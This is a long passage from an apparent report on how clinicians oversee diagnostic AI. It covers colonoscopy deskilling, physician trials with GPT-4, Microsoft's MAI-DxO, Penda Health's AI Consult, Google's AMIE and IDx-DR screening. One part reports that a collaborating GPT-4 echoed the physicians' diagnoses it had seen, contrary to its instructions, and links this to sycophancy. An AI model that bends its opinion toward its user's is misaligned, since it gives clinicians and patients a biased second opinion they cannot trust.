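A doctor who learns with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling": if AI does the difficult part of reading an image, trainees get fewer chances to struggle with it, make mistakes and find out why they were wrong. A before-and-after study can't detect the problem because these trainees have always worked with AI. Researchers would have to compare them with others who learned without it.

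Nobody seems to have tested how colonoscopy trainees perform without AI after training with it. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, in which trainees and other less experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 46.2 percent of patients with AI and 38.2 percent without it. None of the trials tested the doctors afterwards with the AI switched off. A trainee could therefore perform well throughout her training without anyone knowing what she can do by herself. An editorial on the veterans' study, described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warned that AI could become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until she has to work without it.

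The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced endoscopists. They found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9 percent of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that these doctors neither gained nor lost skill. But the final phase came well over a year after the first, and inexperienced doctors would normally be expected to improve in that time, so the result could also mean that the AI slowed their learning. Each doctor had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so none had learned with AI from the beginning.

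*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomized programming experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, those with the assistant scored an average of 50 percent and the others 67 percent. One short task doesn't show what happens over years of training, but early habits may matter a great deal in endoscopy. Altal and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates predicted their performance after training, with little improvement later.

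### Why a less skilled reviewer is a weaker check

Suppose the AI marks 90 of every 100 polyps, an endoscopist finds 75 by herself, and their misses are independent. The AI misses 10 percent of the 25 polyps she misses, so together they miss 2.5. If she later finds only 60 by herself, together they miss 4. They now find 96 polyps instead of 97.5, which a clinic might not notice, but the number they miss rises by 60 percent. If the AI breaks down, she finds 60 polyps instead of 75.

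The real loss could be greater if an endoscopist mainly stops noticing the polyps that the AI also misses. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that AI does little to improve detection of serrated polyps, which are often flat and hard to see. An endoscopist who waits for the AI to draw a box around a polyp is likely to miss these.

An endoscopist also needs skill to reject the AI's false boxes. In one trial, trainees removed harmless growths at a rate of 52.1 percent with AI and 35.0 percent without it. An endoscopist who has lost her skill can probably recover it with practice, but one who never had it needs training, and her clinic has no earlier record that would reveal the problem.

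### Practicing without the AI

The most common proposal is regular sessions with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend them for working doctors, and Levartovsky and Kopylov for trainees. The idea is sensible because skills need practice, but the Polish study gives a reason for doubt. After the AI arrived, the endoscopists still did 47 percent of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice, and their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the AI caused the fall, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked partly without AI and did not get worse, so it is unclear how much these sessions help. Sessions with feedback on missed polyps might work better, but this is untested.

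Sessions without AI also disadvantage patients. Altal and colleagues estimate that less experienced endoscopists would find an adenoma in about one fewer patient for every 15 they examined without AI. Practice on simulators avoids this problem. Altal and colleagues cite a review in which virtual-reality training improved doctors' technique with real patients, but the review did not test whether simulators protect the skills of doctors who use AI.

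Wu recommends that trainees make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. This is awkward in colonoscopy because the AI's box appears while the doctor is still looking. A clinic could delay the boxes or switch on the AI only for a second look, which would take longer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori think such techniques might help, but they have no evidence from colonoscopy. Mori told Lenharo, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

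Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This could reveal a loss of skill that is hidden in the combined figures, though it wouldn't prevent one. It would work better for a large clinic than for an individual. A hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent, and the Polish endoscopists averaged only 76 each over both periods combined. The hospital would also have to start tracking before it installed the AI.

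## Language models as a second opinion in diagnosis

An endoscopist whose skill has faded is a weak check on her software, but even a highly skilled physician may be one if the AI is better at diagnosis. Several trials have put physicians in this position with large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer written questions about almost any disease. A physician can paste a whole case into a language model and get a list of possible diagnoses in seconds, which MYCIN's users could not do.

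### Physicians with GPT-4

An early trial tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had written each answer.

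The physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's median score on the cases was 92 percent when it worked alone. The physicians with GPT-4 therefore roughly passed the second test of oversight, because they did about as well as physicians without it, but fell far short on the first, because they scored well below GPT-4 alone.

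Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians didn't know how to prompt the model. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while 28 percent of the physicians had used a chatbot at most once. *Augmentation or erosion* says the physicians may also have clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

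*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a related trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about how to care for patients, where there is often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that the physicians with GPT-4 also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

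### Who gives the first opinion?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same six cases and scoring system to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a physician. The physician and the AI were each supposed to analyze the case independently. The AI then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis, and the physician could discuss it before giving her final answers.

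The trial assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's opinion first and 43 to write their own answers first, then revise or keep them after seeing the AI's.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion second | 75% | 82% | 87% |

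This time the physicians clearly did better with AI than without it, but they still did not beat the AI alone, which averaged 87 percent (the paper's abstract gives 90 percent, close to the median of 89.5). The gap between the physicians with AI and the AI alone could be due to chance, partly because the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers.

The 75 percent is the initial score of the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion. They then reconsidered the case with the AI's help, but no group reconsidered it without AI. Some of their seven-point gain may therefore have come from taking a second look.

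The overall difference between the two orders could have been due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. This counts against cognitive forcing, at least as a way to raise accuracy. When the AI is more accurate than the physicians, anything that draws them toward its answer will tend to improve their scores.

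Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so these figures don't show how often physicians would catch a serious one. Bokov and colleagues cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

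The AI's opinion was also less independent than its designers intended. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyze the case before considering those answers, but they seem to have influenced it. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When the AI had not seen a physician's answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician working on the same case only 3 percent of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), links this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

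A second opinion is less useful when it is biased toward the first, because the two will share more errors. A simple remedy is to give the AI only the case and record its final answer before showing it the physician's.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the first trial, since the AI alone scored about the same in both. That is plausible, but no group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot. Their physicians were also more familiar with generative AI. 39 percent used it at least weekly, compared with 16 percent in the earlier trial.

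### Results from other studies

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of studies of clinicians who used language models. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform it. AI improved the quality of medical documents, but factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26 to 36 percent. Bokov and colleagues report that in the 2026 reviews, clinicians with AI generally made better diagnoses than clinicians without it. They caution that the size of the benefit varies and that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

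A larger experiment on treatment shows a wider gap. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues asked 250 physicians to plan treatment for patients with complicated lung cancer. A panel of senior specialists had listed what a good plan for each patient should contain. The physicians scored 53 out of 100 without help, 61 when they could search a medical knowledge base, and 66 with an AI system that drew on the same knowledge base. More than half of the gain came with the reference material, just as more than half of the gain in the British abdominal-pain trial came with the paper form.

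The AI's own plans were shorter than those of the physicians who used it, but scored 19 points higher. The scoring may favor the AI, because plans score higher when they mention every requirement, and a busy physician may leave out what seems obvious. The company that makes the system also took part in the study. Still, the physicians' plans left out much of what the AI could offer.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

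The physicians in these experiments received the important findings in writing, but in practice a diagnostician has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built a simulation that includes this step and used it to test MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses, challenging one another's reasoning and choosing the next question or test. The company announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science* in October 2026.

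Park (2026) reports in the Korean article *의사보다 낫네* that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist physicians were right in 36 percent of cases when they could use textbooks and internet searches, and in 22 percent without them. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO was right 80 percent of the time and physicians 47 percent. Microsoft also estimated that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'.

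The reference materials made a considerable difference. In an earlier version of the study, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues and diagnosed only 19.9 percent of the cases. The newer comparison is fairer, but it still tests generalists on cases that hospitals would normally send to a specialist or a team. The emergency cases better reflect ordinary practice, and the AI's lead on them was also large.

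According to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026), much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel arrangement added to it. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so newer models would probably do even better.

The study compared AI with physicians but did not test physicians supervising AI, so neither test of oversight applies directly. The emergency results still suggest how hard such supervision would be. If the AI's errors and the physicians' were unrelated, only the AI would be right in 424 of 1,000 cases, and only the physician in 94. A physician who correctly overruled the AI in half of those 94 cases would gain 47 correct diagnoses. She would lose them all if she also overruled it in one in nine of the 424 cases where only the AI was right. Seeing the AI's reasoning might help her tell these cases apart, but nobody has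 measured how well she would do it.

### What the simulated cases leave out

A simulated patient gives clear answers, while a real one may forget a symptom, play it down or misunderstand the question. Someone also has to examine the patient, because a language model that receives only text depends, like the Leeds program, on the findings entered into it.

Goh and colleagues used cases in which physicians had already selected and summarized the information, and gave this as a reason not to conclude that AI should diagnose patients without oversight. MAI-DxO had to request its information, which answers part of the objection, but it still worked from a case file that someone had prepared.

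The mix of cases is also unusual, because medical journals tend to publish cases with a rare disease or a surprising diagnosis. Many people who visit a doctor have a minor illness that will pass, and the doctor has to decide whether to order any tests. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for these patients, and a set of very hard cases would not reveal this.

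Good care also requires more than a correct diagnosis. A 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, cited by Bokov and colleagues, used 2,400 real hospital cases and found that a model could diagnose accurately without reliably interpreting laboratory results or following treatment guidelines. Today's models are much stronger, so those weaknesses may have shrunk.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

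Simulated consultations are a little closer to practice. In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial of a live AI assistant, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations with the AI's suggestions and 65 percent without them. The benefit outweighed the harm, although some physicians seem to have reached a wrong diagnosis by following the AI.

### AI that checks the clinician in Kenya

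Some of the best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and an internship and often work without a senior colleague to consult. With Penda's AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the clinician makes the diagnosis and the AI checks it, which reverses the usual form of oversight.

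*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the patient's record to a language model after each important step as the clinician fills it in. A green signal means the model found no problem, and a yellow one means there is advice she may want to read. A red alert opens a window that she has to acknowledge before she can continue, though she can still reject the advice. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The team also had to make red alerts less frequent, because clinicians start to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

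Korom and colleagues, who worked for Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a selection of the records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with AI. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study. The clinicians may have learned to give better care, or only to fill in the record in a way that avoided red signals. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

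A randomized trial then tested whether patients benefited (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The trial was *cluster-randomized*, meaning that the researchers randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without AI Consult. If they had randomized patients, an officer could have applied what she learned from the AI to patients in the group without it.

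The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

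The trial did not show that AI helped patients recover. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so serious harm is unlikely. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was ambitious for software that gives advice. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital admissions or deaths.

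Physicians who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan more often in the AI group, with the odds about 70 percent higher for each. Some of this difference could reflect better notes rather than better decisions, since officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes. Better decisions may also have little effect on recovery. The results from Korom and colleagues imply that about a third of visits without AI contained a diagnostic error, while only about 2 percent of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. Most such errors evidently did not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks, perhaps often because the patient would have recovered anyway.

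The trial also shows how clinicians respond to AI advice in a working clinic. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they did not fully follow good advice in at least 723 cases. The panel considered the officers' responses justified in only 284 cases.

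### Should the physician have the last word?

Some researchers conclude that letting humans override AI now makes some diagnoses less accurate. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose group took part in the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists. He proposes that AI decide the cases in which it is confident and that clinicians decide the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

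Goh and colleagues' results support this position, because GPT-4 did much better alone than with a physician in charge. The lung cancer study also supports it for treatment plans, and the red alerts in Kenya show that clinicians set aside good advice with real patients too. Everett and colleagues' trial is weaker support, because the loss was small and may not have been real. No AI treated patients by itself in any of these studies, and MAI-DxO's lead over physicians does not show how well physicians would supervise it.

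The opposing view is that these comparisons measure the wrong thing. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should ask whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, since physicians will be using the AI. This comparison is close to the second test of oversight, which by itself would not reveal any loss caused by humans overriding the AI. Another objection is that a physician contributes examination findings, knowledge of the patient's circumstances, and responsibility for the decision, none of which a written case measures.

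The Kenyan trial best illustrates the first contribution, because all the AI's information about a patient came from what an officer had observed and typed. The officers may also have had good reasons that they did not record for some of their apparently unjustified decisions, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. But the trial had no group in which the AI's advice took effect automatically, so it can't show that the officers' freedom to reject the advice helped anyone. The case for a human veto still depends largely on things researchers have not tested, and the evidence against it comes mostly from written cases.

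The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a physician can supply information without overruling the result. If she disagrees with the AI because the patient told her something missing from the record, she can add it and run the AI again. If the answer doesn't change and she has no further information, her reason for overruling it is much weaker. She can also take responsibility for a diagnosis she would not have reached herself, although she may be reluctant to if she can't explain it.

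Nobody seems to have tested this procedure. A hospital could store the AI's diagnosis before and after the physician adds information, then compare both diagnoses and her final decision with the diagnosis that later tests confirm. This would show whether her information or her veto had improved the result. The answer might be different if the AI also interviewed the patient and the physician only reviewed its conclusions, because she would have fewer observations of her own to add.

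## Physician sign-off after an AI consultation

Google has tested an arrangement in which an AI interviews the patient and a physician reviews its conclusions. The company's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) uses a language model to hold text conversations with patients. In July 2025 Google introduced g-AMIE, or "guardrailed" AMIE, which may question patients but may not tell them what is wrong or what to do. A physician later decides the diagnosis and treatment plan. Google calls this *asynchronous oversight* because the physician and the patient don't have to be available at the same time.

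### Three agents and a review screen

Stutz and Harris (2025), who worked on the system at Google, describe its three AI agents in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*. The first agent talks to the patient in three phases. It starts with general questions about her symptoms and medical history. It then forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it summarizes what she has said, asks her to correct any mistakes, and takes her questions.

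The second agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or plan for that patient. It isn't always clear what counts as such advice. Three medical students who labeled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations reached only 80 percent agreement on which ones contained it.

The third agent writes a clinical note under the four headings that American doctors commonly use: the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. It summarizes the facts first and works out the diagnoses and plan from them. It then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

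The physician reads all this on a screen that Google calls the "clinician cockpit". Ten outpatient physicians helped design it. In hour-long video calls, they explained how they take over a patient from a colleague, then spent 20 minutes sketching the screen they would want. All of them asked for the four-part note, and they also wanted to see the full conversation and edit every section. After making any changes, the physician either sends the message or, if she needs more information, asks for a follow-up visit.

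Access to the conversation is important because the note can leave out details. In one case, g-AMIE omitted the patient's upper-right abdominal pain from its note and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The note would have looked consistent to a physician who read only that.

### One case from start to finish

In one of Google's test cases, an actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with a stomach ulcer. She told g-AMIE that she had a burning feeling in her stomach after meals and had vomited twice in the past week. In response to its questions, she said that she had lost two or three kilograms, that her father had had ulcers, and that she sometimes took ibuprofen for headaches. When g-AMIE summarized this and asked whether it had missed anything, she added that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which is often a sign of bleeding in the stomach.

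She then asked whether it could be cancer. g-AMIE replied that it could not give a diagnosis and that a doctor would review her case and email her instructions.

The draft note listed an ulcer as the most likely cause and stomach cancer among the alternatives. It recommended an urgent camera examination of the stomach, an acid-reducing drug, and a referral to a specialist. The reviewing physician edited the draft and approved the message. Her most useful addition was a warning to go to the hospital if the vomiting returned before the appointment, especially with blood or severe pain.

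But she did not add the name or dose of the acid-reducing drug. The lifestyle advice covered spicy food, large meals and alcohol but left out ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers. When a nurse practitioner or physician assistant interviewed the same "patient", the resulting plan did include advice to avoid such painkillers. Omissions like these are harder for a reviewer to catch than errors in the draft.

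The timing would also matter with a real patient. Someone who might be bleeding internally would have ended the chat expecting an email, and would have received the warning only after a physician opened the case.

### The simulated trial

Google's researchers ran the trial with 60 invented patients. Actors played each patient in three text consultations, one with g-AMIE, one with a primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can diagnose and treat patients, often under some supervision by a physician. The 20 physicians had practiced for about five years or less, and the ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants were typically a little more experienced.

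All the clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's restrictions and write the same kind of note and message. Another 20 physicians, with more experience, then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. A third group of physicians rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats that definitely contained individual advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
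| Chats judged free of such advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Questions about warning signs that were asked | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Cases with the correct diagnosis listed first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 39% | 34% | 33% |
| Messages the reviewer sent, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Favorable ratings for the whole result after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

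A Gemini model scored the diagnoses and next steps against an answer key. g-AMIE uses a model from the same family, which could have biased the scores, but the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans. All three groups left out most of the steps in the answer key.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking AI against clinicians. Stutz and Harris warn that the trial probably understates clinicians' ability significantly, because the researchers designed the procedure around AI's strengths and gave the clinicians no training in it. Physicians learn to choose their questions by thinking about possible diagnoses, and they normally share those thoughts with the patient. One physician broke the trial's rules by telling a pregnant patient that he would order blood work to adjust her epilepsy drug, although that might be exactly what she would need to hear in an ordinary clinic.

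The trial also had no group of physicians who saw patients in their usual way, so it can't provide the second test of oversight, a comparison with a physician alone.

### Did the review improve the draft?

The trial did allow the first test, the comparison with the AI alone, because raters judged each draft before and after the reviewer's edits. The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 percent of the time. For diagnosis, then, g-AMIE and its reviewer did not pass the test, and the reviewers may have done some harm.

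The same reviewers improved the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This may reflect the quality of the drafts more than the skill of the reviewers, since changes to a good draft are more likely to make it worse than better.

In the treatment plans, reviewers' edits tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its advice about follow-up better. Reviewers often added a warning about when to seek urgent care, as in Amy Zhang's case, and they consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. Scores for diagnosis don't reflect these warnings or corrections, although both could matter a great deal to a patient.

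Still, the raters thought that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 26 of the 60 g-AMIE cases. The reviewers had no training for the task, and some of the disagreement may have been about style or the kind of clinic the patient was supposed to be in. The reviewers also complained that they could only send the message or request a visit, when they wanted to be able to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. They might have improved more of the diagnoses if they could have asked the patient one more question.

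Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60 percent as long as physicians took to conduct an entire text consultation in an earlier Google study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a clinician's case, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much wordier. The physicians Google interviewed found the editing mentally demanding. Shorter notes could save more time. Reviewers could also save time by reading less carefully, but this would make their review a less effective check on the AI.

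### A hundred real patients

Google then tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston, this time with a physician watching. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with a new, non-emergency complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days before seeing a clinician. Google's parent company funded the study.

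Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which diagnoses were possible and suggested that they discuss them at the appointment. Its messages went straight to the patient, so the supervising physician was on the loop. She followed the chat through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. She had to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if she saw serious distress caused by the AI, potential for medical harm, or a risk that someone would come to harm. Afterwards she talked to the patient on the same call and corrected any errors.

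The seven supervisors never had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues mention three chats in which a supervisor spoke up during the conversation or at its end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. After the study appeared in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026), Live Well News reported that supervisors had made corrections or additions in up to six chats (*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026).

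The absence of stops doesn't mean the supervisors had nothing to do. Because the study had no comparison group, it also can't show how patients would have fared without the supervisors or without AMIE.

### What zero in 100 can rule out

Suppose some fixed share of chats really needs stopping. The chance of seeing none in 100 is:

(1 − true rate)^100

If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing 100 chats without a stop would be 0.99^100, or 37 percent. The chance would fall to about 5 percent if the true rate were 3 percent, and to less than 1 percent if it were 5 percent. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would produce the observed result less than 5 percent of the time. By that standard, the study rules out rates above about 3 percent but not lower ones.

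Needing to stop 3% of chats would be a lot for a clinic. This one scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so if every patient had chatted with AMIE first, about 44 chats would have needed stopping at that rate. As a rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 chat in 1,000 needs stopping, researchers would therefore have to observe about 3,000 chats without a stop.

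Even the 3 percent limit applies only to patients like those in the study, which excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. Two patients had to leave the study partway through a chat because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or mental health issue that their appointment records had not shown. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed their behavior. The calculation counts only problems that a supervisor recognized as serious enough to stop the chat.

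### Watching live or approving later

Watching AI chats live takes far more physician time than reviewing notes. If an AI chat and a physician's text consultation each take 20 minutes, watching 100 chats would take a physician about 33 hours, while reviewing 100 notes at 60 percent of the consultation time would take 20. The gap is probably wider in practice, because the supervisors in Boston also spoke to each patient afterwards and often had to help them log in and share their screens. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7 percent of those who enrolled couldn't finish because of problems with their devices. All the patients still saw a clinician later, so the watching added to the clinic's work.

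A live supervisor can act quickly, sending a patient to the hospital during the chat or correcting a frightening statement before the patient acts on it. Two of the three remarks that Brodeur and colleagues describe were about possible emergencies, where a delay could be dangerous. When a physician gives approval only after the chat, no person protects the patient during it. If g-AMIE's second agent lets bad advice through, the reviewer can correct it only after the patient has read it.

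Later approval is better suited to catching a wrong diagnosis or a poor plan, because the physician can reread the conversation, look things up and change the plan before the patient receives it. A live supervisor has to follow the conversation in real time, and in Boston she was told to look for danger, which leaves less room to consider whether a rarer disease would fit the symptoms better. But in the simulated trial, reviewers who had time to think worsened more of g-AMIE's diagnoses than they improved.

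Neither method deals well with questions the AI never asks. g-AMIE missed about a third of the warning-sign questions on the trial's checklist, although a good clinician would not ask all of them either. A live supervisor can ask the patient a missing question immediately, while a later reviewer has to notice the gap in a long, fluent note and then request another visit.

Live watching is also the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. However, each supervisor in Boston watched only about 14 chats on average, probably too few for boredom to set in. A clinic could cut the cost by having one physician watch several chats at once, but that would make the monitoring even harder to sustain.

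The Boston study also shows that later review may not happen when nothing requires it. The clinicians received AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read them. g-AMIE's message, by contrast, can't go out until a physician approves it, although the physician could still approve it without reading the note.

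Some services fall between the two methods. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, which limits how long an error can go uncorrected, but physicians must still be on duty whenever patients are chatting. Included Health (2026), an American health care company, has piloted an assistant that answers routine questions itself and passes riskier ones to clinicians. This is a form of deferral, so it depends on the AI recognizing which questions are risky.

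*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) presents having a physician watch the chat live as one way to maximize safety, and having a physician approve the results later as another possibility. Google has not compared the two on the same patients. It could have one physician watch each chat and another, who had not seen it, review the note afterwards. The problems that only the first physician caught would show what a clinic would miss by relying on later approval. Google's nationwide randomized study with Included Health is ongoing, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, and should provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked.

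## Eye screening: diagnosis without a clinician reading each image

In Google's studies of AMIE, a physician either watched the AI's conversation with the patient or approved its conclusions afterwards. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in April 2018, needs neither. The software, now sold as LumineticsCore, analyzes photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage from diabetes. No clinician reads the images, so the human is out of the loop for each diagnosis.

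Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early. But *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, and that 15 years of efforts had not raised the share.

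### From the camera to the result

An operator on the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye and one on the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, the software checks the framing, focus, color and exposure. If the images are not good enough after three attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times. About three-quarters of the people in the trial did not need the drops.

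Once the images pass, separate detectors search for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings into one of two results. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, either the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy and the doctor should refer them to an eye care professional, or the result is negative and the clinic should screen them again in 12 months. Ophthalmologists use the same threshold, recommending yearly checks for people with no retinopathy or a mild form, and closer follow-up or treatment for everyone else.

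### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices in the first half of 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye served as operators after four hours of training.

For comparison, certified photographers then took a second set of images of each participant's eyes. These were three-dimensional and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the first set. Three expert readers at a specialized center in Wisconsin, who did not know the AI's results, graded them by majority vote. IDx funded the trial, but an outside firm kept the software locked so that the company could not change it or see the results early.

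The center could grade 852 participants, and the AI produced a result for 819 of them (96.1 percent). It detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The published sensitivity is 87.2 percent and the specificity is 90.7 percent. The specificity is slightly higher than the figure calculated from the raw counts because Abràmoff and colleagues adjusted it to account for having sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes midway through the study to get enough cases of the disease.

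That recruitment also raised the share of participants with the disease to 24.2 percent, compared with 19.4 percent among the 500 participants recruited in the ordinary way. The table applies the published accuracy to 1,000 patients with usable images at each rate.

| For every 1,000 patients | At the trial's overall rate (24.2%) | At the rate with ordinary recruitment (19.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and referred | 211 | 169 |
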